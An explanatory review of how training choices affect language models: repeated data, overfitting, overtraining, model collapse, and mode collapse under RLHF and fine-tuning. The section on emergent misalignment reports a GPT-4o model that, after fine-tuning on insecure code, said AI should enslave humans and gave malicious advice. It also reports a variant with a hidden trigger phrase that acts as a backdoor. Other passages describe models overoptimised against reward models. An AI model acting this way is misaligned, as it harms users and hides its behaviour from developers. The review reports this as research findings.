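Larger models may also be slower to draw the right conclusions from new facts. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) continued the pretraining of Pythia models on new facts and measured how quickly they memorised the facts and how well they extended them to related categories. For example, a reader who learns that robins have a newly discovered enzyme might expect sparrows to have it too. Larger models memorised faster but made fewer correct generalisations over the first 1,000 steps. Because the comparison holds the amount of new text fixed, it doesn't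 show whether larger models would catch up with more text.

### How often can developers repeat the same text?

Repetition can also damage a model's performance on text outside its training data. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 90% were unrepeated and 10% came from a small set repeated many times. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size.

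The damage was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. Repeated data always made up the same share of training, so more repeats meant a smaller set. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a large set seen a few times is too much to memorise and a tiny set seen thousands of times takes little capacity to memorise, but that memorising a set between these extremes uses much of the model's capacity. The repeats harmed copying most. When 3% of the data was repeated, the worst number of repeats reduced a model's ability to continue a paragraph it had just seen several times to about that of a model a third its size, although overall loss rose only slightly.

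At about 120 repeats, loss followed the usual power law up to roughly 100 million parameters, then rose well above it as larger models began to memorise the repeated set. A developer who had tested only the small models would have expected a large model to perform better than it did.

Repeating the entire training text a few times is much less harmful. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. One with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text was worth:

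D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are then worth as much as one pass over a text 3.7 times as long, but later passes add less and less.

| Passes over the same text | Worth in passes of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |

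By this formula, further passes become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that this was wrong in extreme cases, since the loss of some heavily repeated models rose midway through training. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead treat repeated text as if it were new and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

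P × R × N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant fitted to the results. Doubling the size of the model or halving the amount of different text doubles the penalty. This fitted their own models, which had 15 million to 1 billion parameters, much better than the older formula did, and it also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published results better.

Muennighoff and colleagues used their formula to recommend spending extra computing power mostly on more passes, whereas Lovelace and colleagues used theirs to recommend a larger model and fewer passes. In a comparison with 500 million unique tokens and equal computing power, the older formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the new one for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7 on unseen text, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is e raised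 to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) Each repetition harms a larger model more, but the model can learn enough from the first few passes to make up for that.

The penalty also depends on the training method. Weight decay pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at each step, which makes the network less likely to fit quirks of individual texts. When Lovelace and colleagues made weight decay ten times as strong as usual, the constant P fell by about 70%. Larger models therefore overfit faster under a given training method, but a better method can offset much of the effect.

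### Higher loss and better answers

In supervised fine-tuning, many passes over a small set of examples can improve a model's responses even after its loss on unseen examples starts to rise. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example responses. The loss on unseen examples began to rise after one pass, but they continued for 16 because human ratings and scores from a reward model kept improving.

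This is possible because the loss measures how much probability a model gives to one particular response, while a person judges whether the response they receive is good. Suppose the prompt asks what to cook with leftover rice, and the people writing example responses suggest fried rice half the time and rice pudding the other half. After one pass through the examples, a model gives fried rice a probability of 0.4, rice pudding 0.3 and an irrelevant paragraph about rice farming 0.3. After many passes, it gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

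| | After one pass | After many passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fried rice | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Rice pudding | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Irrelevant paragraph | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Average loss on people's responses | 1.06 | 2.31 |
| Chance of a useful answer | 70% | 99% |

The average loss more than doubles, because the model now gives very little probability to rice pudding. But a user who asks once is much more likely to get a useful answer, although asking ten times for different ideas will produce fried rice nearly every time. Loss and ratings can therefore both rise, and the ratings would not reflect the drop in variety if each rater saw only one response per prompt.

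In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024), Carlsson, Liu and colleagues went much further, training pretrained models for 20 passes on only 2,000 short texts, until the training loss was close to zero. Loss on other text became very high. Yet when the models always picked the most probable token, people preferred their long continuations to those of the original models, even when the original models sampled in the usual way. The effect appeared in models of several sizes and in image-generating models.

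Hyperfitted models often put nearly all their probability on a single token. They rarely recited their training texts, and the quality of their output stayed high when Carlsson and colleagues blocked them from doing so. Ordinary base models tend to fall into loops when they always pick the most probable token, as the smallest GPT-Neo model did in the "man of principle" example. The hyperfitted models looped much less, so the words within one continuation were more varied. This is compatible with very peaked predictions, because a model can write a story with hardly a repeated phrase and still produce the same story on every attempt.

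These models were also less predictable from one training run to the next. Hyperfitting on the same texts in a different order changed many of the tokens a model rated most likely. As with the six-layer networks that learnt to form questions, a finished model's output can be consistent without having been predictable before training.

Carlsson and colleagues tested overfitting on open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable and a repetitive loop is an obvious failure. The benefit may not carry over to questions with one right answer, so the results don't show that overfitting is generally good for a model.

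### Longer pretraining can make fine-tuning riskier

A model may become more fragile during pretraining without any sign of it in the loss. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and gave each the same kind of instruction tuning. After tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been the better model before tuning.

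Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. To find the cause, they pretrained much smaller models for different lengths of time and then added random noise to their parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can undo some of what a sensitive model learnt in pretraining. Smaller fine-tuning steps delayed the problem, but they can also make the model learn less from fine-tuning.

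It is unclear how far this applies to large models. OLMo-1B was trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter, whereas the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 190. If sensitivity depends on that ratio, the problem may be smaller for larger models and worse for small models that developers train for a very long time to make them cheap to run. The drop of over 2% is also modest. The result matters mostly because it contradicts an assumption behind many forecasts, that a base model with lower loss will also be better after fine-tuning.

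### Narrow examples, broad changes

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. On a selected set of free-form questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It claimed, for example, that AI should enslave humans, and it gave malicious advice.

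The model made only one pass over the examples and generalised too widely, so this is not overfitting in the usual sense. Its training on insecure code affected its conversations about humanity, whereas the WinoGrande models failed to carry an answer over to a new layout of the same question. Someone who looked at a few hundred of the code examples would probably not have predicted the effect on those conversations.

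The user's apparent purpose made a large difference. Betley and colleagues trained another model on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the flawed code alone was not the cause. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. This model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a developer who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong, however many times they repeated each question.

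The affected GPT-4o model still gave ordinary answers to the selected questions about 80% of the time. It had also become less predictable, because repeating the same question could produce either a helpful reply or a hostile one.

The evidence on model size is mixed. The effect was weaker in some of the smaller models that Betley and colleagues tried, and a version of their work published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50%. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in three model families, including models with as few as half a billion parameters, by training them on bad medical advice and other harmful text instead of code. Their models' answers were coherent 99% of the time, compared with 67% in the original experiments on open models. The effect therefore doesn't require a large model, and the choice of training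 examples may matter more than size.

The change is often easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found internal patterns of activity associated with the behaviour, including one they linked to a "toxic persona". Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal answers. This fits the idea that the narrow training had strengthened a general way of responding that the model had already learned in pretraining. A developer who notices the problem can probably fix it with little extra training, but noticing it requires testing the model on subjects far from the fine-tuning set.

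### Training on model-written text

The web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and some of it ends up in the training data of later models. A model that learns from its own output may lose rare facts and phrasings that it failed to reproduce in the previous round, which is called model collapse. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether a group of different models resists collapse better than a single model, and whether size makes a difference.

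Hodel and West divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. Each copy then wrote continuations for a set of prompts. The researchers mixed all the continuations, divided them among the copies as the next round's training text, and repeated this for ten rounds. After each round they measured the models' perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text.

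A single model did best at first because it had learnt from all the human text rather than a fraction of it, but its perplexity then rose quickly. A group of four models had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly because each model had seen very little text, but it improved over time. Hodel and West suggest that a model learns almost nothing useful from its own output and repeats its mistakes, whereas output from a model with different training can still contain something new.

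Hodel and West repeated the experiment with a model of 350 million parameters instead of 125 million. Groups of one or two collapsed more severely than before, while groups of four or more did better. The best group size over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. In experiments with two sizes of GPT-2, the best group size was also larger for the larger model.

The larger models had less than three times as many parameters as the smaller ones (350 million versus 125 million), and all were tiny by current standards. In the main experiments, the models generated text by searching for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, which probably removed some variety from the start. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with human text in each round lowered perplexity, most of all for the single model, though the best group size changed little. Real training data would normally contain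 far more human text than that. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human writing, so a rise could come from errors as well as from less varied output. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that larger models collapse faster when they are trained mainly on their own output, but it can't show how much this affects models trained on the web.

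## Reports of mode collapse in tuned models

By 2022, a few studies had found that RLHF made a model's output less varied in particular settings, and users were noticing the repetition. That year, OpenAI sold access to davinci, a GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model tuned to follow instructions. Users could give both models the same prompt and compare the probability of each token. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by janus, collected examples of how the two differed. It popularized the term "mode collapse" for language models, which came from research on an older kind of generative model.

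### Bugs, lawyers and the number 97

When janus asked text-davinci-002 "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, it replied in nearly the same words each time that there is no one answer. It gave many of its tokens a probability above 99%. The base model's replies were far more varied. At first janus suspected that the tuning examples had included a stock reply to controversial questions, and that the question about bugs resembled one closely enough to trigger that reply.

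That explanation became less convincing when janus had the model continue a joke in the style of the message board 4chan, in which a lawyer is hired to represent a Google chatbot. In almost every continuation, the lawyer walked out early in the story. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained few stories like this, so janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to prompts quite unlike the training examples.

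When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the tuned model text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Small changes to the prompt rarely changed the tuned model's most likely number. A completely different prompt often did, but the new number was usually 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from about 10% to 70%. The tuned model could still produce varied numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session, where its probabilities were more evenly spread than davinci's.

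The same may be true of knowledge. Another user, Riley Goodside, asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and got descriptions that rearranged the same rectangles and lines. Janus suspected that the output came from text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions from that model by including in the prompt examples that described each letter in a different way.

Janus also edited text-davinci-002's answers partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. The original answer about whether bugs are real ended by leaving the matter to each individual. After most edits, the model wrote something that fitted the new words and then returned to the same conclusion. In one test, janus inserted a remark that people who believe in bugs naively mistake shadows for substance, and the last sentence was still word for word the same. A further edit finally led to the conclusion that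 bugs probably are real, though the model's confidence in each token was just as high. Janus called these recurring endings attractors, and found nothing like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

### Why a higher temperature does not restore variety

If tuning only made a model behave like its base model at a lower temperature, raising the temperature would undo the change. When Janus raised it for the question about bugs, the answers hardly changed at 1.4. At 1.9 they soon turned into unrelated words, but stayed close to the usual reply until then.

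The arithmetic of temperature explains why. Suppose a tuned model gives the most likely next token a probability of 0.99 and one sensible alternative 0.001, while 9,000 tokens that make no sense in context share the remaining 0.009 equally, or one in a million each.

Dividing the tokens' scores by a temperature of 2 is equivalent to taking the square root of each probability and rescaling. Taking the square root raises the favourite from 0.99 to 0.995, the alternative from 0.001 to 0.032, and each of the 9,000 nonsense tokens from 0.000001 to 0.001, so the nonsense tokens together come to 9. Dividing each value by the overall total of 10.03 gives the last row of the table.

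| Temperature | Favourite token | Sensible alternative | All nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.10% | 0.9% |
| 1.5 | 52.2% | 0.53% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 9.9% | 0.32% | 89.8% |

At high temperatures, the most likely output loses most of its probability, but nearly all of that probability goes to nonsense. The sensible alternative does not rise much above 0.5% at any temperature.

Many sampling programs can discard unlikely tokens before they apply the temperature. If only the top two tokens remained in this example, the alternative would get 3% at temperature 2 and 20% at temperature 5. But the same settings would also raise the chance of nonsense in the middle of a word, where only the rest of the word makes sense. Janus made a similar point about removing extremely likely tokens, which would work only if the program could tell where other words would make sense.

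This matters to anyone who wants to pick the best of several different attempts at a hard problem. Changing the temperature changes the probabilities in the table a great deal, but it doesn't produce more good answers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview by the essayist Gwern, says tuning makes temperature useless for this purpose because the distribution is the same at every setting, which exaggerates how little the distribution changes.

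### A correction about the training method

Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. Janus changed the title, added a correction and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. Under a separate announcement, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a reader described the training method from documentation that OpenAI had just released. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses and on model-written responses that human raters had scored seven out of seven.

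The observations were still valid, but they were now evidence about supervised fine-tuning. Even that conclusion is uncertain. Jan Leike of OpenAI told another reader that the highly rated responses came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If OpenAI had trained some of those models with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior by imitation.

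Janus gave two other examples, both involving a reward model. An appendix to *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* contains samples from a summariser that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model. The summariser put almost every post into the same template, with misspellings such as "postponees" and an invented word, "thoghtwise".

Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about the other example, a model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to write text with positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the opening. Usually the plot got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party. The anecdote is second-hand, and Christiano's team had tried only prompts from fiction. Both models are extreme cases of reward overoptimisation, so they don't show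 how much ordinary RLHF narrows a model that a company would release.

### A test that found no collapse

A researcher at Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work, replied in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023). The researcher tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. The prompts included two from janus's post that asked for a random integer, one as a plain question and the other in a chat with an assistant. The new prompts included a Python session and a command that prints a random number.

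The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher next-token entropy than the two tuned models. The story about the lawyer was also weak evidence, because the narrator left in six of ten continuations from davinci. The reply suggested that RLHF might even protect variety through its KL penalty, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks. The penalty increases as the tuned model's output probabilities move further from those of a reference model.

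The reply acknowledges that it covers few prompts and that its first comparisons used the wrong base model. OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on code-davinci-002, not on davinci. With the right base model, the researcher no longer found any prompt on which the base model clearly had the lowest entropy. The entropy figures were also uncertain because OpenAI's interface didn't give probabilities for all tokens. The continuations of the lawyer story were sampled at temperature 0.3, which would make any model's continuations more alike.

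After OpenAI released its GPT-4 report, the researcher added a note accepting that RLHF can lower entropy. The researcher still made the more modest claim that mode collapse was less clear-cut than many people thought and that there was no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more of it than fine-tuning.

A commenter on the reply objected that next-token entropy may be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a story model chooses among ten equally likely words at each of 200 steps, and every possible story ends at a wedding party. The model's entropy is 2.3 nats at every step and it will almost never write the same text twice, but its entropy over endings is zero. A later study, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, also treats variety in the next token and variety in whole outputs separately, and finds that the stages of tuning affect them differently.

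The commenter proposed comparing whole responses with embeddings. The researcher had already tried this and given up because the embedding model put similar completions far apart. The commenter also reported spending an evening writing Japanese-style verse with both tuned models. text-davinci-003 didn't produce one usable poem, while text-davinci-002 easily varied its topics and forms. One person's evening with two models is weak evidence, but it suggests that random-number tests can miss a loss of variety that is obvious in longer texts.

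### Confidence before and after tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base version of GPT-4 with the version trained by RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, the two were equally accurate on average. The base model was well calibrated, but tuning made its calibration worse.

To see how both can be true, suppose a base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% on each of a thousand questions and is right on 700 of them. After tuning, it might give the same answers with a probability of 95%. It would still be right 700 times, so a user who reads only the answers would see no difference. But someone who used the probabilities to decide which answers to check would expect 50 wrong answers instead of 300, and so would trust too many.

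Tuning rewards the response rated best, so the probability that a tuned model writes an answer need not match how often that answer is right. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes loss of calibration as a possible effect of RLHF. The GPT-4 result is useful for janus's argument because OpenAI knew exactly how it had trained both versions. However, the result concerns short answers to exam questions, so it provides little evidence about stories or poems.

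### Less varied summaries, better results on new material

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their own models to separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts, using about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human choices between pairs of summaries and used it to train the fine-tuned model further with RLHF.

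Both models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in their words and phrases, and also in meaning as measured by embedding distance. How often a model's summaries contradicted or implied each other did not differ meaningfully between the two models.

Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts. If RLHF draws a model towards one style whatever the prompt, as in the wedding-party story, these summaries should become more alike. They became only slightly more alike. In another test, the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model. Across different posts, the chosen summaries were about as varied as those the fine-tuned model produced without this selection, or more so, on the measures of wording and meaning. Selection by the reward model therefore doesn't explain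 the loss of variety on its own.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model's summaries also beat human-written reference summaries more often than the fine-tuned model's did. This was true both for Reddit posts and for news articles, which the training had not included. Both models' performance fell by a similar amount on the news articles. In a separate set of models that follow general instructions, the advantage of RLHF was larger on requests with several steps that built on each other. RLHF can therefore make a model's output more uniform and also make the model less brittle on unfamiliar requests.

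This answers part of the 2023 reply, because RLHF left much less variety than supervised fine-tuning had. However, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety in their first tests of the instruction-following models. They suspected that their measures suited short outputs and that RLHF's longer responses distorted the comparison. The strongest result therefore concerns summaries of about a sentence, where the post being summarized already limits what a good response can contain.

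### Stories that ignore the requested author

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) tested whether tuned models could write as different kinds of people. The prompts specified the author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, the intended reader and the type of story, or left some of these open. Hamilton used 729 combinations of these details with two phrasings of the request, and sampled 1,458 stories from each of three OpenAI models at temperature 1, for a total of 4,374.

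OpenAI trained the oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, only to follow instructions. It added RLHF for text-davinci-003, and then conversational tuning for gpt-3.5-turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time. Hamilton used a program to group the stories by shared vocabulary. Most stories from the two older models fitted no coherent group. Those from gpt-3.5-turbo formed many distinct groups, such as one around the words "kofi, tree, village, man". Names such as Amara and Rachel recurred in its stories no matter how the prompt described the author.

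More groups suggest less variety, because a group forms only when many stories share the same material. Hamilton concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo was close to losing the ability to write as different authors. But the study doesn't isolate RLHF as the cause. OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, yet most of its stories fitted no group, so the clearest change came with the later tuning for conversation. The comparison also had no base model, and Hamilton could not control how OpenAI's training data differed between the three models.

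### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from successive stages of the openly published Tülu 3 method, which applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

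They first asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. All the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, but its answers were much closer to an even spread. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten or more times as far from even. This supports janus's claim about favourite numbers, using a known base model and known training methods. It also shows that a favourite can come from the base model and grow stronger with tuning, whereas janus had found little connection between the base and tuned models' preferences.

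The 70-billion-parameter models, both base and tuned, were further from an even spread than the 8-billion-parameter ones. West and Potts also raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' numbers were still less evenly spread than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to outputs that weren't valid answers, as in the example with 9,000 nonsense tokens.

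When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the tuned models used each number much more evenly overall, but they mostly avoided repeating a number within a list. Ten fair draws from these eleven numbers would all differ only about once in 650 attempts, and would most often include three repeats, as the base models' lists did. Checking only how often each number appeared could have made the tuned models' lists seem random.

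Predictability is a disadvantage in games like rock-paper-scissors, where an opponent who guesses a player's next move will win. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games against a program that had access to the model's move probabilities and chose the best reply to its most likely move. In their version of hide-and-seek, the model picked a hiding place each round and the program searched the most likely one.

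| Player (70 billion parameters) | Rock-paper-scissors: win rate minus loss rate, in points | Hide-and-seek: rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 86% |
| Base model | −15 | 76% |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21 | 53% |
| Tülu, DPO | −34 | 35% |
| Tülu, full training | −34 | 33% |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | 31% |

Every tuned model lost more heavily than the base model in both games, and the same was true at 8 billion parameters. At the larger size, the version with only supervised fine-tuning came closest to the base model. Tuned models were also easier to predict after a win or a tie than after a loss. A real opponent wouldn't see the probabilities, but could learn some of these patterns by playing long enough.

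For the creative test, the 70-billion-parameter models wrote four-line poems on four everyday topics. Crowd workers made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems from the base model, Llama-Instruct and the fully trained Tülu model. They judged the base model's poem the most original on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Their overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Developers who tune a model on preferences like these will reward pleasant poems much more than original ones.

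All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly", and three of its five about coffee begin with "Rich aroma fills the air". The contest included only five poems per model on each of four topics, too few to reliably estimate how much originality tuning removes.

Together with Kirk and colleagues' results, these experiments support janus's main observation that tuning can sharply narrow a model's answers and that raising the temperature doesn't simply reverse this. They don't support the original claim that RLHF is the cause, because supervised fine-tuning also narrowed the output in West and Potts's tests, though usually by less. None of the studies involved editing answers partway through, so the claim that a model returns to its original ending after such an edit still rests on janus's examples.

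### Elias the lighthouse keeper

The repetition persists in recent models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think. They gave each model five simple requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of just 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

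Hamilton and Mimno chose these smaller, cheaper models so that they could afford more stories, but they say that larger models from the same families write in a similar way. A request with no details also leaves a model free to repeat its most common choices. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but leave that for later work.

Olmo 3's training data is public, which made it possible to check where the words came from. The name Elias appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of recent English novels, 52.7 times per million in the stories among Olmo 3's post-training data, and 2,428 times per million in the stories that the four models wrote. Fewer than 4% of the post-training stories contain any of the 11 words, so the models are not simply reproducing what was common in their training.

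The words appeared in 8.0% of the stories that Olmo 3's developers used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, compared with 3.0% of those used for supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning may therefore have strengthened a rare kind of story, but Hamilton and Mimno didn't test this by retraining a model without those examples. They found that many of the other post-training stories were fan fiction or contained adult content, and they suspect that tuning steers models away from such material, leaving lighthouse keepers as one of the safer choices.

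## Why preference tuning narrows the output

RLHF rewards a model for responses that people are likely to prefer and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Even a model trained perfectly towards this goal would often put nearly all its probability on a few responses. Some of the repetition in tuned models therefore comes from the goal itself, and more data or a better optimiser would not remove it.

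### The best possible tuned model

Let π(y) be the probability that the tuned model gives response y to some prompt, π_ref(y) the probability under the reference model, and R(y) the reward. The reference model is usually the model as it stood just before this stage, after supervised fine-tuning. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference model, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. Since R(y) equals β ln exp(R(y)/β), both terms fit into one sum:

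−β × Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β))]

The values π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on the tuned model, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best tuned model is π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) reaches the same result. Perfect tuning therefore multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

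Suppose someone asks what to do on a rainy afternoon, and the reference model suggests baking bread with probability 0.6 and visiting a museum with probability 0.4. Both are good answers, but the reward model scores bread 0.1 higher. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of bread over the museum by e, or about 2.72. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, so the tuned model suggests bread about 80% of the time. With β at 0.02, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, and the model almost never suggests the museum.

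| β | Probability of bread if bread earns 0.1 more | If both earn the same | If the museum earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

A difference of 0.1 may be just noise in the reward model. At low β, the tuned model will be very consistent either way, but which answer it gives could depend on that noise.

The same arithmetic nearly eliminates responses that only a minority prefers. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers one response to another as 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. If 80% of people prefer the bread, d is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of bread over museum by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the model will almost never suggest the museum even though a fifth of the raters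 preferred it.

### Collapse by construction

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses this formula to argue that the objective itself produces collapse under common settings. One such setting is a weak penalty, such as a β of 0.001, which the paper describes as commonly used. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before tuning.

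The other setting is equal rewards, which are normal when a program checks answers and gives every correct one a reward of 1. The exponential factor is then the same for all correct answers, so their relative probabilities stay the same, whatever the value of β. If the reference model uses one valid method a thousand times as often as another, the best possible tuned model will too. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same problem with rare correct solutions.

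Whether this second case counts as "collapse" depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a result diverse only if every high-reward response has a high probability. By that standard, using the method once in a thousand times is a failure, but the tuning didn't cause the imbalance. Equal rewards preserve the 0.6/0.4 split between bread and museum, and many users would be content with that.

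A more familiar explanation blames the direction of the KL penalty. The penalty above is a reverse KL, which averages over the tuned model's own responses. As Lambert explains, reverse KL lets a model settle on one likely kind of response and ignore the others, while forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses, pushes it to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this contrast applies to models too simple to match the target distribution. A large network can come close to almost any target, so it matters more which target the objective defines. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

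β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Equal rewards again leave the proportions unchanged.

The direction of the KL penalty still matters when rewards are unequal. In the rainy-afternoon example, a forward penalty gives bread a probability of 77% at a β of 0.1 and 93% at 0.02, compared with 80% and 99.6% for the reverse penalty. At 0.001, the museum keeps about 0.4% under the forward penalty and essentially nothing under the reverse. But developers may not want the extra variety. In maths training with a small Qwen3 model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results with reverse KL, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

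### Paying more for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the rewards so that the optimum treats all good answers alike. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers above it, the one that the reference model finds most likely becomes the anchor, z. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

R(z) + β × (ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y))

so a good answer earns more the rarer it was. If bread and museum each earn 1 and β is 0.1, the museum's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 1.04. That exactly cancels the reference model's preference, and the optimum is an even split. The price is that the method ignores all differences in quality above the threshold.

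In the simplest test, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. All but one of the ordinary runs came to produce only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. With the adjusted rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still learnt the format.

The ordinary runs narrowed more than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have left the proportions of 1s and 2s unchanged. This is probably because training uses a limited number of samples. The number that comes up more often is reinforced more often, until the other stops appearing and can no longer be rewarded. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward always creates this kind of pressure, and that a KL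 penalty does not remove this pressure and holds it back only if developers tune the penalty carefully. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome.

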